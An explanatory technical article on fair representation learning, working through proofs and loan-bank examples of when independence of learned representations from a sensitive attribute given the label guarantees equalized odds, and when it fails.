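# Does making learned representations independent of a sensitive attribute given the label guarantee equalized odds downstream?

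## What are fair representations and equalized odds?

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that turn data about a person into a list of numbers that is useful for prediction but reveals as little as possible about the person's sex, race or other protected characteristic. Equalized odds is a fairness standard for predictions. A decision rule satisfies it when its error rates are the same in every group. Researchers developed the two ideas separately. Combining them is appealing because whoever prepares the data could then determine, once, how fair all downstream decisions will be.

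### From applicant to decision

A bank that receives loan applications knows some things about each applicant, such as income, debts and postcode, which together form the input, X. Each applicant also has a true label, Y, which is 1 if the person would repay the loan and 0 if the person would default. The bank cannot see Y when it decides whether to lend, so it has to predict it. The sensitive attribute, A, is the group membership across which the bank should be fair, and here it is either 0 or 1.

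Prediction happens in two stages. An encoder, typically a neural network, converts X into a vector of numbers Z, called the representation. A classifier, often a much simpler model, then computes the prediction Ŷ from Z, where 1 means approve and 0 means refuse.

The two stages need not belong to the same organisation. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes a credit bureau that prepares the data, a bank that builds its decision rule on the prepared data, and a government regulator that oversees both. The bank never sees the raw input and is treated as untrusted, because it profits from accurate predictions and may have no reason to care about fair ones. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar arrangement, in which a data owner sells representations to vendors. To release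 Z safely, the owner has to plan for both indifferent vendors, who only maximise accuracy, and adversarial ones, who will use whatever they can find in Z to discriminate on purpose.

Large pretrained models have since made this arrangement common. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang et al., 2025) cites the language models BERT and GPT-4, which other people routinely use as the base for their own text classifiers. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell et al., 2026) describes a general-purpose model for tables of data, trained with fairness as an explicit aim. In the paper's running example, a bank marks gender as the sensitive attribute in a set of labelled examples, and the model then predicts new clients' incomes without needing their gender. The researchers also tested whether other classifiers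 make fairer predictions when they start from the model's representations.

### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and 800 in group 0 and 500 in group 1 would repay. A group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of its members whose true label is positive, so the base rates are 80% and 50%. The table shows the decisions of four imaginary banks that differ only in how they treat group 1.

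| Decisions | Repayers approved (true positives) | Defaulters approved (false positives) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of group approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, all four banks | 720 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Group 1, Ash Bank | 350 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Group 1, Birch Bank | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Group 1, Cedar Bank | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
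| Group 1, Elm Bank | 480 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 96% | 60% | 78% |

The true positive rate is the share of repayers who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get one.

Elm Bank satisfies demographic parity because it approves 78% of each group. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), so Ŷ is independent of A. The criterion does not depend on who repays, and Elm meets it by lending to 60% of the defaulters in group 1 but only 30% of those in group 0.

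Birch Bank satisfies equal opportunity, which compares only the people with the favourable label. Of those who would repay, 90% get a loan in each group. Of those who would default, 30% get a loan in one group and 10% in the other, which equal opportunity permits.

Cedar Bank satisfies equalized odds. Its true positive rates match and so do its false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

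More compactly, equalized odds requires Ŷ to be independent of A given Y, which also covers labels with more than two values. Cedar still approves 78% of one group and 60% of the other. That gap comes entirely from the base rates, because repayers in both groups are equally likely to get a loan, and so are defaulters in both groups. Ash Bank fails all three tests.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds as replacements for demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues repeated two criticisms that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had made earlier. First, demographic parity lets a bank choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will when the bank has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out the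 perfect decision. A bank with perfect foresight would approve everyone who would repay and no one who would default, which here means 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. Equalized odds allows this because both groups then have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero.

Both arguments depend on the label Y being trustworthy. McNamara and colleagues note that where past decisions were biased, a measure that ignores those decisions may be more suitable. Hardt and colleagues warn that measurements of the target can be unreliable or biased, and call for scrutiny from domain experts.

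### The same comparisons, made on Z

The three criteria concern the prediction Ŷ. We can put the same kind of condition on the representation Z, but Z usually consists of many numbers, so we compare whole distributions instead of two percentages.

Marginal independence means that Z is independent of A, so the share of people whose representation falls in any given set is the same in every group. Class-conditional independence means that Z is independent of A given Y. These shares are then equal across groups among repayers and among defaulters, but they may differ when repayers and defaulters are pooled.

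The table contains an example of each kind of independence. Suppose the representation Z is a single number that is 1 for everyone a given bank approves and 0 for everyone else. If the bank is Elm, Z is marginally independent of A, since it equals 1 for 78% of each group. It is not class-conditionally independent, because among defaulters it equals 1 for 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. If the bank is Cedar, Z is class-conditionally independent of A, because among people with the same label it equals 1 at the same rate in both groups. It is not marginally independent, since it equals 1 for 78% of one group and 60% of the other.

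For anything in between, total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P₀, P₁) = sup over events E of |P₀(E) − P₁(E)|.

(The "sup" is a maximum that also works when there are infinitely many events to try.) The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose Z sorts applicants into low, middle and high bands, which contain 20%, 30% and 50% of group 0 and 35%, 35% and 30% of group 1. The groups' shares differ by 15 points in the low band, 5 in the middle and 20 in the high. No combination of bands gives a difference larger than 20 points, so the distance is 0.20. Madras and colleagues describe an event as a yes/no test that someone could run on Z to tell the groups apart. Total variation distance is then the largest difference between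 the groups' rates of "yes" results that any test could achieve, which is why it often appears in arguments about what an unknown classifier might do.

With this measure, class-conditional independence means that the distance between the groups' representations is zero among repayers and zero among defaulters. For the one-number Z built on Elm's decisions, the distance is 0.06 among repayers and 0.30 among defaulters. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) points out that the gap in base rates is also a total variation distance, between the groups' label distributions. Here that gap is 0.30.

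### Why put fairness into the representation?

Leaving A out of the data does not reliably stop a bank from using it, because other features together often reveal it, a problem known as redundant encoding. The classic case is redlining, where lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A bank could still use postcodes this way after deleting race from its data.

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed learning a representation that removes any information that could identify a person as a member of the protected group, wherever it appears in the data, and keeps as much of the rest as possible. Their encoder assigns each person, with certain probabilities, to a small set of prototypes, which are typical points in the input space. It aims to assign the same proportion of each group to each prototype. Following Dwork and colleagues,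 they imagined two parties. An impartial party builds the map from people to representations, and a vendor, who may see only the representations, builds whatever classifier suits its business. They argued that any classification algorithm becomes fair when it runs on such a "sanitized" representation.

That promise has two parts, and both matter to a lender.

The bank would not need to know A, which matters because lenders often do not. Under US Regulation B, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, according to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* guidance for bank examiners. Exceptions include cases where another rule requires the information for monitoring or where the creditor is testing itself. A bank that does not know its applicants' groups will struggle to check its error rates by group, let alone correct them.

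People would not have to trust the bank, either. If Z holds nothing that separates the groups, a vendor who wants to discriminate cannot use Z to do it. *FARE* (2022), a later method in the same line, relies on this division of labour, in which data producers are responsible for fairness and even hostile consumers cannot undo it. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, similarly hope that other parties could in principle use the cleaned data without any risk of disparate outcomes. But they caution that a downstream user with a more powerful model than the one that cleaned the data may be able to recover what the cleaning was supposed to remove.

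The approach became popular, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) includes many of the most prominent bias-reduction methods in this family. But Zemel and colleagues sought marginal independence to achieve demographic parity. Their representation pools repayers and defaulters, and equal proportions in the pooled group do not make the error rates equal, as the Elm Bank example shows.

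### Correcting the finished predictor instead

Hardt and colleagues instead left the model's training unchanged and adjusted the trained predictor's decisions, which is called post-processing.

Ash Bank could achieve equalized odds by randomly changing some of its decisions. For each group 0 applicant it approves, it would roll a die and refuse the loan on a six. For each group 1 applicant it refuses, it would roll a die and grant the loan on a six. On average, it would then approve 600 of the 800 repayers and 50 of the 200 defaulters in group 0, and 375 of the 500 repayers and 125 of the 500 defaulters in group 1. Both groups would have a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, which satisfies equalized odds. However, an average of 120 repayers in group 0 would lose loans they would otherwise have received.

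When the predictor produces a score instead of a yes or no, the adjustment can use different cutoffs for different groups. Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. Under a single cutoff, among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. One cutoff per group is enough to achieve equal opportunity. Equalized odds required two cutoffs per group in their study, and people whose scores fell between them were accepted or rejected at random.

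The adjustment needs only the joint statistics of score, group and label, not the inputs behind the score. But whoever applies it must know each applicant's group when making the decision, because the die roll is interpreted differently for groups 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues rule out post-processing for this reason, since they assume that A is available only during training. Someone must also be willing to repeat the adjustment for every new predictor. A credit bureau that releases Z to a dozen banks can't count on the banks knowing each applicant's group or being willing to make the adjustment.

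It would be convenient to achieve equalized odds, the 2016 standard, with the 2013 method of learning fair representations, by replacing marginal independence with class-conditional independence. Zhao and colleagues proved that if a representation Z has exactly the same distribution in every group among people who share the same label Y, then every classifier that computes its prediction from Z alone satisfies equalized odds for that label in that population, regardless of who built it or why. The guarantee loosens by a measurable amount when the independence is only approximate. It can fail altogether when the independence holds only against linear predictors, when the task or the population changes, or when the recorded labels are wrong.

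## Why does independence given the label imply equalized odds?

A yes/no classifier whose only input is Z divides the possible values of Z into a set that leads to approval and a set that leads to refusal. If repayers in both groups have the same distribution over those values, any such classifier approves the same share of repayers in each group. The same goes for defaulters. The full proof is much the same, but it makes the required assumptions explicit.

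### The proof

Suppose first that Z can take only finitely many values, as in *FARE*. Say there are three, and in each group 50% of the repayers get the first value, 30% the second and 20% the third. A bank that approves applicants with the first or third value approves 70% of the repayers in each group. There are eight ways to choose which values to approve, and in all eight the percentage of repayers approved is the same for both groups, because it is a sum of the same numbers.

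When Z is a vector of real numbers, we use sets of values instead of sums. Let Ŷ = h(Z), where h is any function that maps each value of Z to 0 or 1, and let E be the set of values that h maps to 1.

1. The prediction is 1 exactly when Z falls in E. So for every group a and label y, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Z ∈ E | A = a, Y = y).
2. Class-conditional independence means that, for a given label y, the right-hand side is the same in every group, whatever the set E is.
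3. The left-hand side is therefore the same in every group too. With y = 1 this gives equal true positive rates, and with y = 0 equal false positive rates.

(Strictly, E has to be a set with a well-defined probability, which is true of any classifier that someone could build.)

This is Proposition 3.1 of Zhao and colleagues, who prove it with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two groups assign to any set of values. A yes/no prediction has two outcomes, approval and refusal, and each corresponds to a set of values of Z. The distance between the groups' predictions therefore can't exceed the distance between their representations, and it is zero if the representations are at distance zero. The same inequality gives a bound when the distance between representations is small but not zero. Zhao and colleagues work with two groups and note that their results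 extend to more.

The argument holds regardless of how the bank found h. Even if the bank used training records that list every applicant's group to find the most discriminatory rule available, that rule would satisfy equalized odds, provided that its decisions depend only on Z.

The encoder can also use A. In *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2019), the encoder receives both the person's data and the sensitive attribute, and draws Z at random from a distribution that depends on both. The proof still holds because it uses only the distribution of the resulting Z. The proof also applies to each label separately, so a representation that is independent of A among repayers alone still guarantees equal opportunity.

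### Scores and random decisions

Many classifiers compute a score and then apply a cutoff. If the score R is computed from Z alone, then R is above a cutoff t exactly when Z falls in a particular set, so the proof applies at every t. Raising or lowering the cutoff changes the bank's true positive and false positive rates identically in both groups.

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds for a score R as independence of R from A given Y. Any predictor that uses only such a score, including a cutoff, then satisfies equalized odds. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) defines equalized odds for predictions of any type by requiring that, among people with the same label, every event involving the prediction has the same probability in each group. The proof works unchanged for this definition. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) also give the result in *Is Invariance All You Need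 for Algorithmic Fairness?*, both for risk scores and for decisions made by thresholding them.

A bank may also decide partly at random. Let q(z) be the probability that it approves someone whose representation is z. Its approval rate among people in group a with label y is then the average of q(Z) over those people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = E[q(Z) | A = a, Y = y].

For each label, both groups' rates are averages of the same function over the same distribution, so they are equal. This requires the random element to be independent of A given Z and Y. A fresh die roll meets this condition, but Ash Bank's die does not because the meaning of a six depended on the applicant's group.

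### Could a weaker condition give the same guarantee?

No, as long as the guarantee has to cover every classifier. Suppose that every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds. Pick any set E of values and consider the classifier that approves an applicant exactly when Z is in E. By assumption it has equal true positive and equal false positive rates, so

P(Z ∈ E | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Z ∈ E | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

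Since E could be any set, the two groups' distributions of Z agree on every set, which is what class-conditional independence means.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, call a representation adversarially fair if every classifier built on it is fair. For equalized odds, a representation Z has this property exactly when it is independent of the sensitive attribute A given the label Y. Some papers can therefore apply the name "equalized odds" directly to a representation. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) does so when the conditional mutual information I(Z; A | Y), which measures how much Z reveals about A once Y is known, is zero. It is zero exactly when Z and A are independent given Y. Song and colleagues use the same quantity because, they argue, a fairness notion for representations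 should cover any classifier someone might build on them.

A single classifier can satisfy equalized odds even if Z is not independent of the applicant's group given Y. A classifier that approves everybody does so on any representation, and one that predicts Y perfectly does so even if Z also reveals the group. An audit that finds equal error rates for one bank's classifier is therefore weak evidence about another bank's.

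*Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency* (Zhang and Zhou, 2024) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Zhang and Zhou trained a small network on 60% of the Adult dataset, which records census respondents' incomes, with a penalty that pushed its predictions towards demographic parity. They then adapted the network to the remaining 40%. In a plot of the representations of people with positive predictions, men and women still formed two visible clusters, though less distinct ones than without the penalty. A plot is weak evidence, and the penalty concerned demographic parity, not equalized odds. But the result is unsurprising, because constraining one classifier's output doesn't require removing information about sex from the underlying representation.

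### A worked example

Suppose two new groups have 1,000 applicants each, with base rates of 60% and 30%. The representation is a single number, 0 or 1. In both groups it equals 1 for 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, so it is independent of A given Y.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 600 | 300 |
| Repayers with Z = 1 | 480 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Defaulters | 400 | 700 |
| Defaulters with Z = 1 | 80 (20%) | 140 (20%) |
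| All applicants with Z = 1 | 560 (56%) | 380 (38%) |

A bank that sets Ŷ = Z has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The only other deterministic rules are approving people with Z = 0, which gives rates of 20% and 80% in both groups, approving everyone, and approving no one. Every possible classifier satisfies equalized odds, as the proof requires.

The bank still selects 56% of group 0 and 38% of group 1, so Z carries some information about group membership. A probe that guesses group 0 when Z = 1 and group 1 when Z = 0 is right for 560 + 620 = 1,180 of the 2,000 applicants, or 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Among the 900 repayers, however, Z doesn't help predict group membership, because two thirds belong to group 0 whether Z = 1 (480 of 720) or Z = 0 (120 of 180). The probe does better than chance only because Z is related to repayment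 and repayment is more common in group 0.

How large can such differences get? Write π₀ and π₁ for the two base rates. As Parikh and colleagues point out, each group's overall distribution of Z is a mixture of its repayers' and its defaulters' distributions, weighted by the base rate. Under class-conditional independence the groups share the ingredients and differ only in the weights:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = π_a × TPR + (1 − π_a) × FPR,

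where TPR and FPR are the common true and false positive rates. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

selection gap = |π₀ − π₁| × |TPR − FPR|.

In this example, the selection gap is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, the difference between 56% and 38%. The second factor, TPR minus FPR, is at most 1 because both rates lie between 0 and 1. The selection gap therefore can't exceed the gap in base rates, and the two are equal for a perfect classifier. Zhao and colleagues prove this bound as Theorem 3.1, with a slightly longer proof.

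The same subtraction works for any set of values of Z, so it also limits the probe's accuracy. If Z is independent of A given the label and the groups are of equal size, that accuracy can't exceed 50% plus half the base-rate gap, which is 65% in this example. A higher score means that Z leaks A within at least one label. A lower score doesn't rule out such a leak, because the overall signal may still be weak.

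Equalized odds also allows overall error rates to differ between groups. Zhao and colleagues show that, for a classifier that satisfies it, the gap in overall error equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. Both rates are 20% here, so the bank misjudges 20% of each group. If it approved everyone instead, it would still satisfy equalized odds, but it would be wrong about 40% of group 0 and 70% of group 1.

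### What the proof assumes

The guarantee rests on six premises:

- The whole vector Z, and not just each of its coordinates, has exactly the same distribution in every group among people with the same label.
- The classifier receives Z and nothing else about the applicant, apart from random numbers unrelated to A.
- The encoder stays frozen, so that the Z used for decisions is the Z for which independence holds.
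- The label used to compare error rates is the label on which the independence was conditional.
- The applicants come from the same population within each label, meaning that Z has the same distribution for each combination of group and label as it did when independence was established.
- The records of Y and A are correct.

The guarantee can fail when the task or population is new or the records are faulty, but it can also fail when none of these is true.

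### Coordinates that are harmless only on their own

Lechner and colleagues construct an example with eight equally likely people, two for each combination of group and label. The representation has two binary coordinates, Z₁ and Z₂.

| | Repayers' values of (Z₁, Z₂) | Defaulters' values of (Z₁, Z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Group 1 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

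In every cell of the table, Z₁ is 1 for exactly one of the two people, and so is Z₂. Each coordinate is therefore independent of A given Y, and a bank that saw only one of them could not violate equalized odds. But the coordinates match for everyone in group 0 and differ for everyone in group 1, so their exclusive-or equals A, and a bank that sees both can tell the groups apart perfectly. If it approves people whose coordinates match, it approves all of group 0 and none of group 1, whether or not they would repay. The true positive rate and the false positive rate are then both 100% in group 0 and 0% in group 1, the largest violation possible.

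An audit that checks a representation one coordinate at a time would miss this. Two representations that each guarantee equalized odds may also fail to guarantee it when combined. If one credit bureau sells Z₁ and another sells Z₂, each can truthfully promise equalized odds to a bank that buys only from it, but neither promise covers a bank that buys from both. Lechner and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the greatest unfairness a malicious bank could achieve, because the bank can always ignore the new feature and use its old rule.

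### A classifier that receives more than Z

In the example with base rates of 60% and 30%, suppose the bank breaks even on a loan when the applicant has a 70% chance of repaying. Of the 940 people with Z = 1, 720 (77%) would repay. If the bank sees only Z, it therefore lends to all of them and refuses everyone else, which satisfies equalized odds.

Among people with Z = 1, 480 of 560 would repay in group 0 (86%), but only 240 of 380 in group 1 (63%). If the bank also sees A, it keeps lending to people with Z = 1 in group 0 but stops lending to group 1 altogether. Its true positive rates become 80% in group 0 and 0% in group 1, and its false positive rates become 20% and 0%. The representation hasn't changed, and the bank doesn't intend to discriminate. It is responding to the difference in repayment rates between the groups among people with the same Z, which also causes the conflict between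 equalized odds and calibration by group.

The proof requires that the classifier's inputs, taken together, be independent of A given Y. The guarantee would therefore no longer hold if we added a postcode that reveals group membership, just as it wouldn't if we added A itself.

The group-specific cutoffs of Hardt and colleagues also make the prediction depend directly on A. They would usually break equalized odds if applied to a score that already satisfies it, because the two groups would be at different points on the same curve of true positive rate against false positive rate.

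Papers on fair representations tend to build this premise into their definitions. Luo and colleagues define a downstream model as a function from the representation to a number, and Parikh and colleagues state that neither the encoder nor the prediction step receives A. Of these two restrictions, the proof needs only the one on the prediction step.

### An encoder that keeps learning

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further for a particular task. If fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, the encoder produces a new representation, and a proof about the old one no longer applies.

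Even a tiny change to the encoder during fine-tuning can break equalized odds. Suppose that X contains the 0-or-1 signal S from the worked example and a postcode that reveals the group exactly, coded as G = 0 for group 0 and G = 1 for group 1. The original encoder outputs Z = S, which is independent of A given Y. Fine-tuning gives the postcode a small weight, so the new encoder outputs Z = S + 0.1 × G. Z is now 0 or 1 for group 0, and 0.1 or 1.1 for group 1. A bank that approves only people with Z = 1 approves 80% of the repayers in group 0 and none in group 1. Training for accuracy alone could easily produce such a weight, because the postcode helps to predict repayment even when S is known.

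Fine-tuning seems to add demographic information in some cases and remove it in others. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) reports that probes recovered much less gender information, especially from the final layers, after BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base were fine-tuned to predict people's occupations from short biographies. The paper suggests that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the classification layer. But the proof shows that a classification layer cannot create unequal odds from a representation that is independent of gender given occupation. If the fine-tuned classifiers had unequal error rates for men and women within an occupation, then the representations they used must still have differed by gender within that occupation.

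*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that on some datasets, fine-tuning for the target task made the protected attribute harder to recover from the representation. On two collections of Twitter posts, fine-tuning made it easier to recover, and the encoder picked up information about the author's race, gender or age while learning to classify sentiment or detect mentions.

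Results on frozen representations therefore don't show what happens once other people retrain the model. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) notes that many studies of bias in pretrained models look only at frozen representations, and examines whether reducing bias in an encoder still helps after someone else fine-tunes it. If a credit bureau sends banks only the finished vectors, they can't alter the encoder, but if it sends the encoder's weights, any bank can retrain them, and the proof then covers only the banks that don't.

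## Is it enough to remove the attribute without regard to the label?

Parikh and colleagues describe marginal independence as the most common goal in practice for fair representation learning. It means that nobody can predict A from the representation Z at all, which sounds stronger than class-conditional independence. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained an encoder against an adversary, a second model that tries to predict A from Z. They reasoned that if the adversary does badly, Z holds little or no information about A. Marginal independence stops a bank from approving the groups at different rates, but the bank could still approve mostly repayers in one group and mostly defaulters in the other.

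### Marginal independence gives demographic parity

The proof for equalized odds also works without conditioning on the label. If Z is independent of A, Z falls in any set at the same rate in both groups, so every classifier built on Z approves the same share of each group. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) states this as a theorem for any algorithm that uses only the representation.

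Madras and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering an adversary that predicts the group from Z. Any classifier that selects the groups at different rates can also be used to predict the group. Ash Bank approves 78% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so an adversary that predicted group 0 for everyone Ash approves and group 1 for everyone else would be right for 780 + 600 = 1,380 of the 2,000 applicants, or 69%. If no adversary can beat 50%, no classifier built on Z can have a selection gap. More generally, the best adversary's score, on a suitable scale, is an upper limit on the selection gap of every classifier that uses Z.

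However, this adversary is not given Y. Elm Bank approves the same share of each group, so the adversary could not use the bank's decisions to predict group membership, even though the bank's false positive rates differ between groups.

### Why the two kinds of independence conflict

A representation that is independent of the sensitive attribute, both with and without conditioning on the label, would guarantee demographic parity and equalized odds. But when the label is binary and base rates differ between groups, any such representation is useless for predicting the label.

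Suppose Z satisfies both, and take any set E of its values. By class-conditional independence, the probability of landing in E is the same in both groups for repayers, q₁, and for defaulters, q₀. Weighting these by the base rate π_a gives

P(Z ∈ E | A = a) = π_a q₁ + (1 − π_a) q₀ = q₀ + π_a (q₁ − q₀).

By marginal independence, the left-hand side is the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

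(π₀ − π₁)(q₁ − q₀) = 0.

If the base rates differ, then q₁ = q₀. This holds for any set E, so Z has the same distribution among repayers as among defaulters and carries no information about Y. Every classifier built on Z therefore has equal true and false positive rates.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove the same result for a single classifier. If it satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, then either the groups have equal base rates or the classifier's true positive rate equals its false positive rate. In their hypothetical example, a bank screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, 200 of whom would. The bank can satisfy both criteria by passing 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group, but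 choosing applicants at random would give the same rates. If it instead passes 70% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group, it passes 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones, which violates statistical parity. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a version of the conflict for linear predictors.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that the proof needs the label to be binary. Suppose borrowers default, pay late or pay on time, in the proportions 25%, 50% and 25% in group 0 and 40%, 20% and 40% in group 1. Let Z be 1 for everyone who pays on time and a random half of those who pay late, and 0 for everyone else. Z is independent of group given the label because the same rule applies to both groups, and independent of group overall because it equals 1 for half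 of each. It is also informative about payment. This example contradicts the

 claim by Parikh and colleagues that the conflict extends to labels with more than two values whenever the groups' label proportions differ.

### What equal selection rates do to the error rates

Suppose a bank approves 45% of applicants in each of the two groups of 1,000, whose base rates are 60% and 30%. Suppose it also satisfies equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 70% in both groups. These figures determine the false positive rate in each group.

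| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants approved | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| Repayers approved | 420 of 600 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Defaulters approved | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 240 of 700 (34.3%) |

Group 1 has fewer repayers, so the bank has to fill more of that group's 450 places with defaulters. If it instead equalized the false positive rates, for example at 30%, the true positive rates would be 55% in group 0 and 80% in group 1. To equalize both at this selection rate, it would have to approve 45% of the repayers and 45% of the defaulters in each group, which is again a lottery. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that demographic parity is compatible with equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, but not with both.

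The unequal false positive rates also make group 1 look worse afterwards. Of the 450 borrowers in each group, 30 default in group 0 (7%) and 240 in group 1 (53%). Barocas and colleagues describe a similar effect in hiring. When a company hires carelessly from only one group, that group's hires perform worse, and the group acquires a bad track record because of how the company chose.

Real credit scores show a gap of this kind. Barocas and colleagues used the 2003 scores that Hardt and colleagues had analysed, and imagined a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it gains on a good one. When the lender maximised profit subject to equal acceptance rates, the false positive rate for black people was more than three times the rate for Asian people. This result concerns parity in general, not representation learning, because the lender set cutoffs on an existing score. Parikh and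 colleagues did test a learned representation, and making it nearly independent of A widened the equalized-odds gap on Dutch census data from 0.05 to 0.31.

### Equal base rates do not solve the problem

If the base rates are equal, the factor π₀ − π₁ is zero and the conflict disappears. Class-conditional independence then implies marginal independence, because each group's representation is a mixture of the same two distributions in the same proportions. But the converse is false, so a marginally independent representation can still allow unequal odds.

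Let A and Y be independent fair coin flips, so that half of each group would repay. Let Z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when A and Y differ and 0 when they match.

| | Repayers (Y = 1) | Defaulters (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 (A = 0) | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
| Group 1 (A = 1) | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |

In each group Z is 1 for half the people, so it is independent of A, and no adversary that sees only Z can guess the group better than chance. If a bank sets Ŷ = Z, it approves every repayer and no defaulter in group 0, but every defaulter and no repayer in group 1. The true positive rates are then 100% and 0%, and the false positive rates are 0% and 100%. This is the extreme case of the uneven selection that Hardt and colleagues warned about.

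A profit-seeking bank would have no reason to use this rule when the groups are equal in size, because Z doesn't help predict repayment. Z does help if the groups differ in size. Suppose group 0 makes up 80% of applicants and everything else stays the same. Then 80% of applicants with Z = 1 repay, compared with 20% of those with Z = 0. A bank that cares only about accuracy would set Ŷ = Z, which is right for everyone in group 0 and wrong for everyone in group 1, giving 80% accuracy overall.

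An encoder trained for accuracy might well find a better representation than this one, but marginal independence does not rule this one out, and an audit that tries to predict A from Z alone would not flag it. An audit that trained separate probes on repayers and defaulters would detect the problem, because within each label Z determines the group exactly.

### Parity forces errors when base rates differ

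Hardt and colleagues observed that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out how far from perfect a predictor must be. If e₀ and e₁ are the groups' error rates, every classifier that satisfies demographic parity has

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

The proof compares how many people a bank approves with how many would repay. Let s_a be the share of group a that the bank approves.

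1. Approving a defaulter pushes s_a up relative to the base rate π_a, and refusing a repayer pushes it down. The difference s_a − π_a is therefore the share of the group that the bank wrongly approves minus the share it wrongly refuses.
2. The error rate e_a is the sum of those two shares, so |s_a − π_a| ≤ e_a.
3. Under demographic parity both groups have the same selection rate s. By the triangle inequality, |π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − s| + |s − π₁| ≤ e₀ + e₁.

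Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 60% and 30% and a selection rate of 45%. The bank has 450 loans for the 600 repayers in group 0, so it must refuse at least 150 of them. In group 1 it has 450 loans and only 300 repayers, so it must lend to at least 150 defaulters. The error rate in each group is therefore at least 15%, and the two rates sum to at least 30%, the gap in base rates. A lender that knew exactly who would repay could achieve these minimums, but it still wouldn't satisfy equalized odds, because its true positive rates would be 75% in group 0 and 100% in group 1, and its false positive rates 0% and 21.4%.

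So at least one group has an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap. The errors need not be shared evenly. If the same lender approved 60% of each group, it would make no mistakes in group 0 and misjudge 30% of group 1. If group 1 were a tenth of all applicants, the overall error rate would be only 3%, and a lender that looked only at that rate could easily miss the problem.

Zhao and Gordon also give a version for classifiers that satisfy demographic parity only approximately:

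e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − |s₀ − s₁|.

This version explains why class-conditional independence avoids the forced errors. It lets the selection rates differ by |π₀ − π₁| × |TPR − FPR|, and substituting that gap into the bound gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| × (1 − |TPR − FPR|).

The lower bound is zero for a perfect classifier. Zhao and colleagues say that it vanishes under class-conditional independence, which is true in that the condition alone no longer forces any errors. For an imperfect classifier, the bound stays above zero. In the example where Z equals 1 for 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, it is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. The actual error rates sum to 0.40 because Z predicts repayment only moderately well. As Zhao and colleagues note, removing the lower bound is necessary for small errors in both groups but does not ensure them.

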